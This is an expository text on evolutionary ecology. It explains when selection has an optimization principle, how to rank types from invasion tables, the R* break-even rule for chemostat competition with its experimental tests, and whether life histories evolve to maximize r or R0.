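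Epidemiologists traditionally use R0, the number of new infections per infected host, as their optimization principle. Lion and Metz (2018), in *Beyond R0 maximisation*, point out that this requires one-dimensional feedback. Most diseases have at least one of the features that Lion and Metz list as leading to several dimensions, including infection by several strains at once, partial cross-immunity, more than one route of transmission, differences between hosts, and spatial structure.

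Gyllenberg and colleagues call the existence of an optimization principle "highly nongeneric", meaning that most small changes to a model will destroy it. A principle requires that all traits, however many there are, act through a single score and that all environments fall into a single order. In the perennial plant example, one extra effect of crowding, on spring seeds, can be enough to eliminate the principle.

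Gyllenberg and colleagues attribute the many optimization principles in textbooks to the habit of simplifying models to make the mathematics easier. Metz and colleagues similarly observe that models with convenient formulas for both ψ and φ are a small minority of all possible models but are common among those people devise. If a theorist lets crowding affect only a single death rate, or describes the environment by total population density alone, that choice often guarantees an optimization principle before the theorist asks any question about evolution.

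This explanation is plausible, but the argument from genericity concerns the space of possible models, and real populations are not a random sample from that space. If many natural populations are each controlled by a single bottleneck, such as a shortage of nest sites, effectively one-dimensional feedback could be common in nature even though it is rare among possible models.

Work on life cycles gives this possibility some support. Gyllenberg and colleagues report a result by Claus Rueffler and co-workers for a broad class of models in which organisms pass through a finite number of stages and the population is steady. A loop is a route from one stage through the life cycle back to the same stage. An optimization principle can be absent only if the environment has at least two components and the life cycle has at least two loops containing an evolving trait and at least two that crowding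 affects. The original perennial plant has two evolving loops, one through autumn seeds and one through spring seeds, but crowding affects only the autumn loop, so a principle exists. Simple life cycles therefore often have a principle even if nobody designed them to. But meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that a principle is absent, and no one has yet found a complete rule for which life cycles have one.

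### Principles as deliberate simplifications

A theorist may still build a model with an optimization principle on purpose. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann did so in a companion paper, *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes* (2008), to isolate the effect of environmental feedback. They built a family of models that each had such a principle, so that they could change the form of the feedback and compare the results without heavy computation. The relation between adult mortality and age at maturity differed greatly from one form of feedback to another.

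When the environment acts through one number with a monotone effect, a theorist can also skip most of the four-step search for an ESS. Solving β(X, φ) = 0 for φ gives the score of type X, and the theorist then only has to find the type with the highest score.

The principle also largely settles whether evolution can reach the ESS. Every successful invasion among clonal types raises ψ, so evolution cannot cycle. The population ends up at the highest ψ if large mutations can produce any available type, but it may stop at a local peak if mutations are small.

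An optimization principle is also useful when it holds only approximately. Metz and Geritz studied models whose invasion fitness is close in value, slope and curvature to that of a model with a principle. If the departure is small enough and ψ is reasonably smooth, the trait values toward which populations evolve are still local ESSs and lie near the peaks of ψ. Some pairs of types can now coexist, but they are few, and later mutations eventually return the population to a single type.

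This is the best defence of the textbook models, since no real population meets the exact condition. But it is only a partial defence, because the proof does not specify how small the departure must be, and there is no general method for finding a given model's approximate ψ. Someone who relies on an approximate principle has to show that the neglected feedback is weak, for example by adding it to the model and checking that the predicted trait barely changes.

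When a model has an optimization principle, two types with different scores cannot coexist for long, so lasting diversity cannot evolve in that model. Lion and Metz stress that R0 maximization excludes the diversification of pathogens. A researcher who wants to know why a pathogen circulates as several distinct strains therefore needs a model in which more than one environmental number matters.

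## Ranking types by who can invade whom

Competition experiments can show which strains invade which without revealing what each strain does to its surroundings, so a biologist may have a table of invasion outcomes but no environments to compare. Gyllenberg and Service worked out when a single score can reproduce such a table.

Types can sometimes be ranked by counting how many others each can invade. In the pairwise invasibility plot for the chemostat, each plus sign in a type's row marks another type that it can invade. The row for efficiency 0.5 contains six plus signs, the rows for 0.4 and 0.6 contain four each, those for 0.3 and 0.7 two each, and those for 0.2 and 0.8 none. Each type can invade exactly the types with a lower count, so the count is an optimization principle for these seven types. It can be computed without knowing that the microbes compete for food.

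### Conditions on the table

As the two-type constraints showed, a score ψ must satisfy sign s(Y|X) = sign[ψ(Y) − ψ(X)] for every pair of types. The right-hand side compares ordinary numbers, so invasion must follow the same rules as comparisons between numbers. One rule is sign antisymmetry:

s(Y|X) > 0 exactly when s(X|Y) < 0.

In words, Y can invade X exactly when a few X individuals would die out among Y. The other rule is transitivity:

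if s(Y|X) ≥ 0 and s(Z|Y) ≥ 0, then s(Z|X) ≥ 0.

If Y at least holds steady among X, and Z at least holds steady among Y, then Z must at least hold steady among X. Gyllenberg and Service proved that these two conditions are also sufficient, under mild continuity assumptions.

Antisymmetry fails under mutual invasion, as in the sex-ratio example, and under mutual exclusion, as in the driving example. Transitivity can fail even when every pair has a clear winner. LibreTexts' *Frequency Dependent Selection* gives the example of male side-blotched lizards, which have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are the strongest and take females from blue males. Blue males form close bonds with their mates, which keeps yellow males away. Yellow males look like females and sneak matings in the territories of orange males. In simplified form, the invasion table is:

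| Rare type ↓ / Common type → | Orange | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Orange** | 0 | + | − |
| **Blue** | − | 0 | + |
| **Yellow** | + | − | 0 |

A score would have to rank orange above blue, blue above yellow, and yellow above orange, which is impossible. One such rock-scissors-paper cycle among the possible types rules out an optimization principle.

Cycles may not be common. According to *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest*, they seem fairly rare among land plants but are common among marine organisms that live attached to one spot. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Rock, Paper, Scissors* (2020) describes a simulation model that accounts for their rarity in nature. But even if cycles are rare, optimization principles need not be common, because either mutual invasion or mutual exclusion is enough to prevent an optimization principle.

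If Y declines among X while X holds steady among Y, ψ would have to rank Y both below X and level with it. Antisymmetry rules out this case, which is neither mutual exclusion nor a cycle in the strict sense. Anyone who checks for the three kinds of failure instead of antisymmetry must therefore include their "weak" versions, in which some of the strict inequalities may be ties, as Metz and Geritz do.

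### From an order to a number

When both conditions hold, all types can be ranked from worst to best, with ties. The remaining step is to assign each rank a number. Counting how many others each type can invade works for a finite set of types, but if the trait varies continuously, a type may be able to invade infinitely many others.

Gyllenberg and Service solved this by adapting a theorem of Georg Cantor about ordered sets. They assumed that the trait space is separable, which means that some list of types Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, … comes arbitrarily close to every possible type, just as fractions come arbitrarily close to every real number. They also assumed that s(Y|X) has no jumps when either the mutant's or the resident's trait changes while the other stays fixed.

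The idea is easiest to see when the possible traits form one connected set, such as an interval. A type gets half a point if it can invade Z₁, a quarter of a point if it can invade Z₂, an eighth for Z₃, and so on. The total never exceeds 1, however long the list. If Y can invade X, then Y can also invade every listed type that X can, so its total is at least as high. It is strictly higher because some listed type ranks strictly between X and Y. Without one, every trait would be either no better than X or no worse than Y, and s would have to jump at the border between the two groups.

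A ranking without continuity may have no score. Suppose that the taller of two plants always wins, and that seed size decides only between plants of equal height. This ranking is antisymmetric and transitive. But a score would have to give each height its own interval of the number line to hold the different seed sizes, and the line does not have room for a separate interval for every possible height. Here s jumps, because a plant with larger seeds can invade residents of its own height but cannot if it is even slightly shorter than they are.

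The construction is of little use for prediction. Metz and Geritz point out that it takes infinitely many steps, so a theorist would have to approximate the score by random sampling. It also requires the very invasion outcomes one wants to predict. They conclude that a score derived from the ecology in advance can be a computational tool, but a score reconstructed from the outcomes only helps to classify them.

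### Tests on a pairwise invasibility plot

For a trait that is a single number, a pairwise invasibility plot shows the whole table of signs, so one can check the conditions by eye. Antisymmetry appears as skew symmetry, meaning that reflecting the plot across its diagonal swaps pluses and minuses and leaves zeros unchanged. If a plus lands on a plus, the two types can invade each other, and if a minus lands on a minus, neither can invade the other.

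To test for transitivity, Gyllenberg and colleagues look for a rectangle, with sides parallel to the axes, that has minuses at two opposite corners and pluses or zeros at the other two. In the lizard table, the columns for orange and blue and the rows for blue and yellow form one. Yellow can invade orange but not blue, so blue would need a higher score than orange. But blue holds steady among blue and cannot invade orange, so orange would need a higher score than blue. Under the continuity assumptions, an optimization principle exists exactly when the plot is skew symmetric and contains no such rectangle.

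Zeros away from the diagonal provide a further check, because they mark pairs of different types that are neutral towards each other. If an optimization principle exists, such types must have the same score. Every third type must then fare equally against both, so the columns above them must show the same pattern of signs. In the chemostat plot, the columns for 0.3 and 0.7 are identical. If ψ has two peaks with a dip between them, four trait values may share a score, and Metz and colleagues show a plot in which the column above each of the four has the signs minus, plus, minus, plus, minus. A lower peak of ψ can produce a closed loop of zeros off the diagonal, but the other lines of zeros must then have matching wiggles. If a loop appears without them, no optimization principle exists.

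For a continuous trait, Gyllenberg and colleagues prove that skew symmetry and matching columns are enough, without a separate search for cycles. Suppose a plot satisfied both conditions but contained a cycle in which Y can invade X, Z can invade Y, and X can invade Z. As the trait value moves from Y towards Z, it starts at a type that can invade X and ends at one that cannot, so it must reach a first type T that ties with X. Since X can invade Z, T can too. But Y cannot invade Z, so some type U between Y and T ties with Z. Like Z, U must lose to X. But U comes before T, the first type that cannot invade X, so U can invade X. This contradiction rules out the cycle.

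When several traits evolve together, a single flat plot can't show which types can invade which, but one can still draw a curve through the space of possible traits and plot only the types along it. According to Metz and colleagues, the full model has an optimization principle exactly when the model along every such curve has one. Finding one curve without a principle therefore proves that the full model has none, but finding principles along a sample of curves only suggests that the full model has one.

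### Direction and speed

Metz and Geritz give a formula that separates the direction of selection from its strength. A model has an optimization principle exactly when one can write its invasion fitness as

s(Y|X) = f(Y,X) × [ψ(Y) − ψ(X)],

where f is always positive. The difference in scores determines whether the mutant grows, and f helps determine how fast. The formula adds no new restriction, because dividing s by the difference in scores gives a suitable f whenever the scores differ.

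For the chemostat with D = 1, inserting the resident's food concentration into the growth rate gives

s(Y|X) = [Y(1 − Y) − X(1 − X)] / [X(1 − X) + Y²].

The score is therefore ψ(X) = X(1 − X), and f is 1 divided by the denominator. In the Hassell model, ψ is ln(a)/b and f is the mutant's sensitivity to crowding, b(Y). The type with a = 10 and b = 2 scores about 0.153 higher than the type with a = 20 and b = 3. The first type invades at a rate of 2 × 0.153 ≈ 0.31, and the second, when rare, declines at a rate of 3 × 0.153 ≈ 0.46. The two rates have opposite signs, as antisymmetry requires, but differ in size.

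The formula also rules out singular strategies that attract a population and then let it split in two. If the functions are smooth, the selection gradient is G(X) = f(X,X) × ψ′(X), so small mutations always move the population up the slope of ψ. At a singular strategy, ψ′ is zero, and the curvature of the resident's fitness landscape and the slope of G both equal f × ψ″. A peak of ψ therefore attracts populations and resists invasion, while a trough does neither.

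It also provides a quick check on a plot with equal scales on both axes. Where another line of zeros crosses the diagonal at a peak or trough of ψ, it must normally cross at a right angle. The chemostat plot passes, since its second line of zeros is Y = 1 − X.

### One environmental number without a common order

The lizard table shows that a cycle can arise with only one environmental variable. We can label the environment created by orange males 1, the one created by blue males 2, and the one created by yellow males 3. Every sign in the table depends only on the rare type and this number.

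However, the number does not have a monotone effect. As it goes from 1 to 2 to 3, orange males hold steady, then spread, then decline. Renumbering the environments does not help, because each environment is the best for one type and the worst for another. Orange males do best among blue ones, blue males among yellow ones, and yellow males among orange ones.

This argument shows only that cycles are logically possible, not that a particular mechanism produces them. In a real model, the number would be a physical quantity, such as soil acidity, and how each population grows would limit which tables could arise. Metz and Geritz argue, under some simplifying assumptions, that one-dimensional feedback normally gives every pair of types a clear winner. The acid-soil plants described earlier are an exception, because neither could invade the other when rare. Where their argument holds, experiments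 on isolated pairs may show no sign of a cycle, which appears only when someone compares the results for three types.

### What counts as frequency dependence

Biologists often call selection frequency-dependent if the type that does better depends on which type is common. They also use the term in other ways, and Heino, Metz and Kaitala (1997) tried to separate these uses in *The Enigma of Frequency-Dependent Selection*. In classical population genetics, selection is frequency-dependent if the ratio between two types' fitnesses changes with their proportions in the population. Some biologists use the term more narrowly, for selection that favours rare types and so lets several types coexist.

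The classical definition becomes awkward once crowding limits a population. In the nest-site model, crowding scales every type's multiplication equally, so the ratio stays constant. Heino and colleagues change the model slightly so that crowding subtracts the same amount from every type's multiplication per generation. Suppose one type would double without crowding and another would multiply by 2.5. When the first is the resident, crowding must subtract 1 to hold its numbers steady, so the first multiplies by 1 and the second by 1.5. When the second is the resident, crowding must subtract 1.5, so the first multiplies by 0.5 and the second by 1. The ratio of the second type's multiplication to the first's rises from 1.5 to 2, which makes selection frequency-dependent by the classical definition, even though the second type wins whichever is common.

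Heino and colleagues call this case trivial frequency dependence, a term they use whenever the feedback environment has one dimension. If it has two or more, they call the frequency dependence weak, and within that class they call it strong if types can stably coexist. Metz and Geritz base their definition on signs alone. They call a model frequency-independent if its invasion fitness is antisymmetric and transitive, which is the same as having an optimization principle. The two schemes classify some models differently:

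| How the environment acts | Heino and colleagues | Metz and Geritz |
|---|---|---|
| Scales every type's multiplication equally | None | Independent |
| Through one number with a monotone effect | Trivial | Independent |
| Through one number, but without a common order of environments | Trivial | Dependent |
| Reduces the survival of young and separately delays their maturity, without extra deaths | Weak | Independent, if only brood size evolves |

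In the last row, two environmental variables affect the growth rate, but the delay does not change the lifetime number of offspring. Whether a type can grow depends only on its brood size and the survival of its young, so types with larger broods always win.

Metz and Geritz keep the term "strong" for pairs of types that can coexist, but they give "weak" a new meaning. Heino and colleagues apply "weak frequency dependence" to every model with several feedback dimensions, including those in which no ranking comes close to working, whereas Metz and Geritz apply it only to the models described earlier that nearly have an optimization principle.

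## Pessimization and the R-star rule

An invasion table records the results of competition between types. When the environment affects the types through a single number, and that effect is monotone, a biologist can predict those results by growing each type alone and measuring the conditions it leaves behind, because the type that leaves the worst conditions wins.

Each successful mutant spreads until it has made conditions too poor for the resident type it replaces. The next mutant has to grow in these poorer conditions, and it makes them poorer still. Each rise in the trait score ψ thus brings a fall in φ, the quality of the environment, so every optimization principle comes with a pessimization principle. In the end, Gyllenberg and colleagues write, "the worst attainable world remains", together with the types that can just cope with it.

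In one example, crowding adds the same death rate to every type at every stage of life. A type that would grow at 0.3 a year without these extra deaths increases until the extra death rate reaches 0.3 a year. If a type that would grow at 0.5 a year without them then takes over, the extra death rate rises to 0.5 a year. Evolution in this population maximizes the extra death rate.

In this argument, "worst" describes only how well any given type would grow in the environment, not how many individuals live there or how other species fare. Microbes competing for food in a chemostat illustrate the difference.

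### The break-even food level

The earlier chemostat example had one evolving trait and a made-up trade-off. Microbiologists usually describe growth with two measured constants. If R is the concentration of the limiting nutrient, the growth rate of type X is

ρ(X|R) = μmax·R/(K + R) − D.

D is the loss rate, the fraction of the vessel's contents that flows out per hour. The maximum growth rate μmax is the rate the microbes approach when food is unlimited. K is the half-saturation constant, the food level at which they grow at half that maximum. Setting the growth rate to zero gives μmax·R = D(K + R), and therefore

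R* = K·D/(μmax − D).

This break-even level is called R-star (R*). If the food level is above R*, the microbes multiply and eat more, so the level falls. If it is below R*, the outflow removes microbes faster than they divide, and the food recovers. When a population grows alone, the food level therefore settles at that population's R*. The population washes out if μmax is below D or if the food level in the inflow is below R*.

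When a mutant enters this vessel, the food is at the resident's R*. Every type grows faster on more food, so the mutant can invade exactly when its own R* is lower. The food level is therefore a pessimization principle, and −R* is the matching optimization principle. Grilli, Micali and colleagues (2024), in *Microbial coexistence in a chemostat setting*, prove the rule for two strains and extend it to any number.

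The formula for R* depends on the shape of the growth curve, but the rule only needs growth to rise with food. *A numerical approach to determine mutant invasion fitness and evolutionary singular strategies* (Fritsch, Campillo and Ovaskainen, 2018) uses the same test in a model that tracks the mass of every cell and lets mutations change how cells divide. It computes whether a mutant would grow at the food level set by the resident, even though no simple formula gives that level.

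The number of microbes does not determine which type wins. In the model of Grilli and colleagues, a population's density equals its yield, the number of cells it makes from a unit of food, multiplied by the food it removes. If the inflow contains 10 units of food, a type with an R* of 1.33 and a yield of 1 reaches a density of 8.67. A type with an R* of 0.71 and a yield of one half reaches only 4.64, but it wins because its R* is lower, and yield does not appear in the formula for R*. Evolution has then lowered both the food level and the number of microbes. Richer inflow would support more cells of either type without changing which one wins.

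### The winner depends on the loss rate

Consider two types. Type A has μmax = 1.0 and K = 4, so it grows fast when food is plentiful. Type B has μmax = 0.6 and K = 1, so it grows more slowly at best but needs little food to come near its maximum. The formula gives a different winner at each of two loss rates:

| | Loss rate D = 0.25 | Loss rate D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R* of type A | 1.33 | 4 |
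| R* of type B | 0.71 | 5 |
| Growth of A when rare among B | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Growth of B when rare among A | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Winner | B | A |

The two growth curves cross at a food level of 3.5, where both types grow at about 0.47 per hour. The contest ends at a food level where B grows faster if the loss rate is below 0.47, and at one where A grows faster if the loss rate is above it. At a loss rate of 0.6 or more, B washes out however much food the inflow contains.

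This reversal is consistent with the theorem. The experimenter sets D, and no microbe can alter it, so each value of D defines a separate model with its own ranking. Evolution minimizes the food level in every model, but the combination of traits that achieves this differs. When D is very small, R* is roughly D·K/μmax, so selection favours a high μmax/K, which is 0.25 for A and 0.6 for B. When D is close to the maximum growth rates, μmax matters most. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* (2015) likewise explains that the winner is always the genotype that can match the loss rate on the least nutrient, but that the growth parameter this favours varies with the loss rate.

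Scarce food therefore does not necessarily favour slow, frugal types. *Effect of the dilution rate on microbial competition* (2017) applies the calculation to *Nitrobacter* and *Nitrospira*, two bacteria that feed on nitrite, and concludes that *Nitrobacter* can outcompete *Nitrospira* at low nitrite levels only if the loss rate gives it the lower break-even value.

The rule also doesn't predict how long exclusion takes. At D = 0.25, a few B cells among A double their numbers about every 7.5 hours. At D = 0.45, B still has the lower R* (3.0, versus 3.27 for A), but doubling takes about 72 hours. *Diverse drug-resistant subpopulations of Mycobacterium tuberculosis are sustained in continuous culture* (2016) reports simulations of tuberculosis bacteria in which one resistant type should eventually exclude the others, but only after a very long time. If an experiment ends early, slow exclusion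 can look like coexistence.

### Forecasting the winner

Hansen and Hubbell (1980) tested the rule with bacteria that could not make the amino acid tryptophan, which they supplied as the limiting nutrient. They first grew each strain alone to measure μmax and K and calculated the break-even levels. Then they put two strains into one vessel, with loss rates of 0.06 to 0.075 per hour:

| Contest | μmax (per hour) | K (µg per litre) | R* (µg per litre) | Result |
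|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0.81 and 0.91 | 3.0 and 310 | 0.24 and 22 | *E. coli* won |
| Two strains of *E. coli* | 0.68 and 0.96 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.20 and 0.14 | The second strain won |
| The same two strains, with an antibiotic that slows the second | 0.68 and 0.41 | 1.6 and 0.9 | 0.20 and 0.20 | Both persisted |

In the first contest, the strain with the higher maximum growth rate lost. In the second, the strains had the same K, so the one with the higher maximum growth rate won. The third contest is the most persuasive because Hansen and Hubbell used the antibiotic to make the two break-even levels equal, and the strain that had been losing then survived.

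The ecologist David Tilman and his colleagues found similar results with diatoms, algae that need silicate to build their glassy shells. In warm water, *Synedra* growing alone left less silicate than *Asterionella* did, and it displaced *Asterionella* when they grew together. Below about 20 °C, *Asterionella* left less silicate and displaced *Synedra*. Temperature, like the loss rate, changes the algae's ranking, but they do not control it.

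Reviewers have disagreed about how well the wider evidence supports the rule. In *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, Miller, Burns and colleagues recall that their 2005 review covered 1,333 papers citing Tilman's theory but found few well-designed tests, mostly in laboratories or small experimental systems and mostly on freshwater algae and plants. They counted eight experimental papers in favour of the R* rule and five against. In *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?* (2007), Wilson and colleagues re-examined the same 13 papers and judged that 12 supported the rule and the other did not meet the conditions for a proper test. They also pointed to many further experiments with bacteria and plankton. Both sides can be largely right, since the support is strong for small organisms in controlled vessels but there are few good tests of anything else.

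### Whether R* falls under selection

These contests were mostly between species or strains that already differed. The pessimization principle also predicts that when one nutrient limits a single evolving population, each successful mutation will lower the R* for that nutrient.

Bernhardt, Kratina and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*, using the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. They started with five populations, four each descended from a single cell and one genetically mixed, and kept separate lines of each in chemostats short of phosphorus, nitrogen or light. Other lines were grown under salt stress, in previously used medium or with an ordinary, balanced supply of resources. After about 285 generations, they grew ancestors and descendants under identical conditions, measured their growth at ten levels of each resource,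 and calculated the break-even levels at a loss rate of 0.56 per day.

| Limiting resource | Change in the break-even level for that resource |
|---|---|
| Phosphorus | Fell in all five populations, by 43 to 85 percent |
| Nitrogen | Fell in two (by 14 and 34 percent), unchanged in two, rose in one (by 47 percent) |
| Light | Unchanged in three, rose in two (by 12 and 28 percent) |

The phosphorus result is large and matches the principle's prediction. The nitrogen and light results are weak support at best. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that the ancestors may already have been near their best for nitrogen and light. This would explain why some populations did not change, but not why R* rose in three. In the model, a mutant with a higher R* cannot invade, so either some harmful mutations spread by chance, or growth over three days in fresh medium did not measure exactly what selection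 had acted on in the chemostats.

The trade-off between types A and B also appears in these data. Populations with higher maximum growth rates tended to have higher break-even levels for all three resources, although the relationship explained only 11 to 30 percent of the variation.

Gallego and Narwani (2022) tested the rule outdoors in *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*. They filled 16 tubs of 110 litres each with diluted lake water and its natural algae. For ten weeks, they kept four tubs short of nitrogen, four short of phosphorus and four short of light, and gave the other four a balanced supply. They then measured the break-even levels of 21 strains from seven species. Species with lower levels tended to do better, but these levels explained only about 22 percent of the variation in success, and two species accounted for most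 of the pattern.

One of the species, *Desmodesmus armatus*, was common enough to compare before and after about 70 generations. Its break-even level fell under nitrogen shortage and, less certainly, under light shortage. The level rose under phosphorus shortage, yet the species still came to dominate those tubs. Gallego and Narwani think that selection favoured cells that store phosphorus. The formula for R* assumes that growth depends on the current nutrient level in the water, but a cell with a store can grow on what it took up earlier. Storage may have been especially useful in tubs that received nutrients once a week. The comparison rests on very few strains per treatment, so it is better evidence of a weakness in the measurement than of how often the rule fails.

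### Two limiting resources

Tilman's best-known experiments used two resources at once. *Asterionella* reaches half its maximum growth rate at about 0.04 micromoles of phosphate per litre, against 0.25 for another diatom, *Cyclotella*. The order is reversed for silicate, at 3.9 for *Asterionella* and 1.4 for *Cyclotella*. *Asterionella* won when the water supplied more than about 97 times as much silicate as phosphate, so that phosphate limited both species. *Cyclotella* won when the ratio was below about 6 and silicate limited both. The two species coexisted at ratios in between.

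At these intermediate ratios, *Asterionella* growing alone runs short of silicate first and leaves enough for *Cyclotella*, which needs less of it, to grow. *Cyclotella* growing alone runs short of phosphate first and leaves enough for *Asterionella*. Each can therefore invade the other, which would be impossible if a single score determined the winner. The effective dimension of the feedback is two, because whether a type grows depends on both concentrations. Water with little silicate and ample phosphate is better for *Cyclotella* but worse for *Asterionella* than water with ample silicate and little phosphate, so "the worst environment" is undefined.

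Hsu, Cheng and Hubbell (1981), in *Exploitative competition of microorganisms for two complementary nutrients in continuous cultures*, analysed this kind of competition mathematically and found all four outcomes of classical competition theory. Either type may win outright, both may persist (mutual invasion), or whichever was more common at the start may win (mutual exclusion). The last two outcomes rule out an optimization principle.

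Some pairs of types can still be ranked when there are two resources. Each type's requirements can be plotted as a line showing the combinations of the two resources on which it just holds steady. If one type's line lies entirely below the other's, that type needs less of whichever resource is scarce, and it wins. *Desmodesmus armatus* came close to this in the outdoor tubs, with low requirements for nitrogen, phosphorus and light. Bernhardt and colleagues also did not find that a lower requirement for one resource in *Chlamydomonas* came with a higher requirement for another.

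Their calculations still show that ranking the evolved populations by a single score would fail for nearly half of 698 pairs, even though the populations all belong to one species and differ by at most a few hundred generations of evolution. They predicted the outcome for each pair from the populations' measured nitrogen and phosphorus requirements and the proportions in which each takes up the two nutrients. One population would exclude the other in 52 percent of pairs, both would persist in 28 percent, and the starting numbers would decide the outcome in the remaining 20 percent. These are forecasts, because no pair was grown together.

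### One resource that fluctuates

The rule can fail with a single resource too, if its level keeps changing. Types A and B show why. Over a long period their growth rates are

ρ(A) = average of R/(4 + R) − D,

ρ(B) = 0.6 × average of R/(1 + R) − D.

If D = 0.25, a constant food level of 0.71 holds B steady, while A declines. If there is instead no food half the time and a level of 5 the other half, B divides at a rate of 0.5 when there is food and not at all otherwise. This averages 0.25, so B again holds steady. But A divides at 0.56 when there is food, which averages 0.28, so it increases. The two environments are equally good for B, but A can grow in only one of them. No single measure of food can therefore determine whether each type grows, so the effective dimension is at least two.

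A chemostat with a steady inflow does not produce such swings by itself, but a living resource can. Armstrong and McGehee (1980) modelled two consumers of one living resource. The first consumer's growth rises in proportion to the resource, and the second's levels off when the resource is plentiful. The second has the lower R*, so it can invade when the first holds the resource steady. Without the first, however, the second consumer and the resource go through cycles of boom and crash. Because its growth levels off, the second consumer gains little from the booms and needs a higher average resource level than it would if the resource were steady. This average can be high enough for the first consumer, whose growth depends only on the average, to return.

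Fluctuations alone do not break the rule. They add a dimension to the environmental feedback only when the types' responses to the resource differ in shape. If A and B had the same K, both would depend on the same average, and the type with the higher μmax would win however the resource fluctuated. The Hassell model keeps its optimization principle under chaotic fluctuations for a similar reason.

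Predators that differ in handling time, the time they spend on each catch, meet this condition. Berardo and Geritz (2021), in *Analysis of a functional response with prey-density dependent handling time*, explain that slow feeders do better than quick ones when prey is rare, because they extract more from each catch when the next is hard to find. Quick feeders have the advantage when prey is common. Two such predators can share one prey species, but only while the populations fluctuate.

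Berardo and Geritz then let a third kind of predator evolve, one that abandons its catch sooner when live prey is plentiful. Even a slight tendency to do this lets it invade a population of either fixed type, or of both together. As the tendency strengthens, the predator and prey populations eventually stop cycling, and two predators can no longer coexist on the one prey.

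## Growth rate or lifetime offspring: what life-history evolution maximizes

Most animals and plants must mature before they can breed, and the age at which they mature affects both how many offspring they have and how soon. Life-history theorists have usually predicted this age by maximizing either r, the growth rate, or R0, the lifetime number of offspring. The two often predict different ages. Pacific salmon, for example, breed once and die, so a type that breeds at age α has r = ln(R0)/α. At the age where R0 peaks, breeding slightly earlier barely lowers R0 but reduces α, which raises r. *The geometry of reaction norms yields insights on classical fitness functions* (Breck, Simon and colleagues, 2020) shows that r peaks at a younger age than R0 whenever r is positive.

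In the environment that an ESS creates, the same strategy maximizes both r and R0, so the dispute concerns other environments. A biologist may know how an organism grows and breeds with plenty of food and space, and want to know which measure, calculated for those conditions, predicts what will evolve under crowded ones. Mylius and Diekmann showed that the answer depends on how crowding affects the organism.

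### When evolution maximizes r, R0 or neither

Consider again a form of crowding that adds the same death rate μ at every age. The chance of being alive at age a then shrinks by a factor e^(−μa). In the equation that defines r, this has the same effect as raising r by μ, so r itself must fall by exactly μ:

r(X|E) = r(X|EV) − μ(E),

where EV is the empty ("virgin") environment. The type with the highest r in an empty habitat can bear the most extra deaths, so evolution maximizes r.

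Now suppose that crowding multiplies every type's lifetime offspring by the same factor φ(E), for example by killing the same fraction of all newborns:

R0(X|E) = φ(E) × R0(X|EV).

A type with an R0 of 5 in an empty habitat can replace itself when only a fifth of its newborns survive crowding, and a type with an R0 of 4 cannot. Evolution therefore maximizes R0 in the empty habitat. Metz and colleagues point out that R0 can be multiplied by survival in this way when the evolving trait and crowding affect separate stages of life.

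Under other kinds of crowding, evolution maximizes neither measure. In *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018) model crowding that lowers survival by different amounts at different ages. If it affects only the young, the ESS maximizes R0, and if it affects all ages equally, the ESS maximizes r. Cases in between produce a continuum of strategies that maximize neither. Dańko and colleagues also explain that the older distinction between r-selected and K-selected species did not settle what evolution maximizes because it rested on the logistic equation, which does not specify whether crowding reduces births or increases deaths.

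Metz and colleagues give the exact conditions, which apply when populations settle at a steady size. For r measured in some reference environment E0 to be an optimization principle, it must be able to serve as the score ψ in the trait form of the general theorem:

sign r(X|E) = sign α(r(X|E0), E),

where α increases with r(X|E0). The condition for R0 is the same, with ln R0 in place of r.

This condition may hold for one reference environment and fail for another. In the Hassell model, for example, growth rates measured at a high level of crowding identify the winner of the two types compared earlier, but growth rates in an empty world do not. Metz and colleagues say that evolution "just maximizes" r if r is an optimization principle whichever reference environment one chooses. This requires the equation to hold without the signs:

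r(X|E) = α(r(X|E0), E).

The two environments must rank all types by r in the same order, because maximizing r in E and in E0 must give the same answer for every set of available types, including every pair. The condition for R0 has the same form. Extra deaths at all ages meet the condition for r, because they lower every type's r by the same amount. A cut in lifetime offspring that is the same for all types meets the condition for R0. Metz and colleagues consider such cases "considerably rarer still" than optimization principles in general.

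### One organism, three answers

Metz and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model of maturation. Juveniles die at rate μJ and mature at age T. Adults then reproduce at rate T − 1 and die at rate μA. Waiting longer makes an adult more fertile, but fewer juveniles survive the wait. Lifetime offspring number is

R0 = (T − 1) × e^(−μJ·T) / μA,

and r is the solution of

(T − 1) × e^(−(r + μJ)·T) = r + μA.

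(The appendix of the 1996 paper omits the minus sign from this exponent in one place, but the formulas that follow from it are correct.) Let both death rates be 0.25 a year in an empty habitat.

If crowding cuts everyone's births by the same factor, evolution maximizes R0. The logarithm of R0 changes with the age at maturity, T, as ln(T − 1) − T/4, which peaks where 1/(T − 1) = 1/4, so T evolves to 5.

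If crowding adds the same death rate at all ages, evolution maximizes r. At the maximum, r + 0.25 equals 1/(T − 1), and substituting this into the equation for r gives (T − 1)² = e^(T/(T − 1)). The solution is T ≈ 3.1, with r ≈ 0.23.

If crowding kills only juveniles, evolution maximizes neither r nor R0 in the empty habitat. Setting R0 to 1 and solving for the juvenile death rate shows that a type can hold steady up to a rate of

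ln[4(T − 1)]/T.

This is the optimization principle, and it peaks at T ≈ 2.4.

The table shows how much of each kind of crowding the three winning types can bear:

| Age at maturity | Extra death rate at all ages | Cut in births | Extra death rate of juveniles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.21 | 3.1-fold | **0.47** |
| 3.1 | **0.23** | 3.9-fold | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.19 | **4.6-fold** | 0.30 |

R0 is the right measure when crowding kills a fixed fraction of newborns, because every type then loses the same share of its offspring. The last column differs because crowding in the maturation model raises the death rate until maturity, so types that mature later lose a larger share. An extra juvenile death rate of 0.4 reduces R0 from 4.6 to 0.6 for the type that matures at age 5, but only from 3.1 to 1.2 for the type that matures at 2.4.

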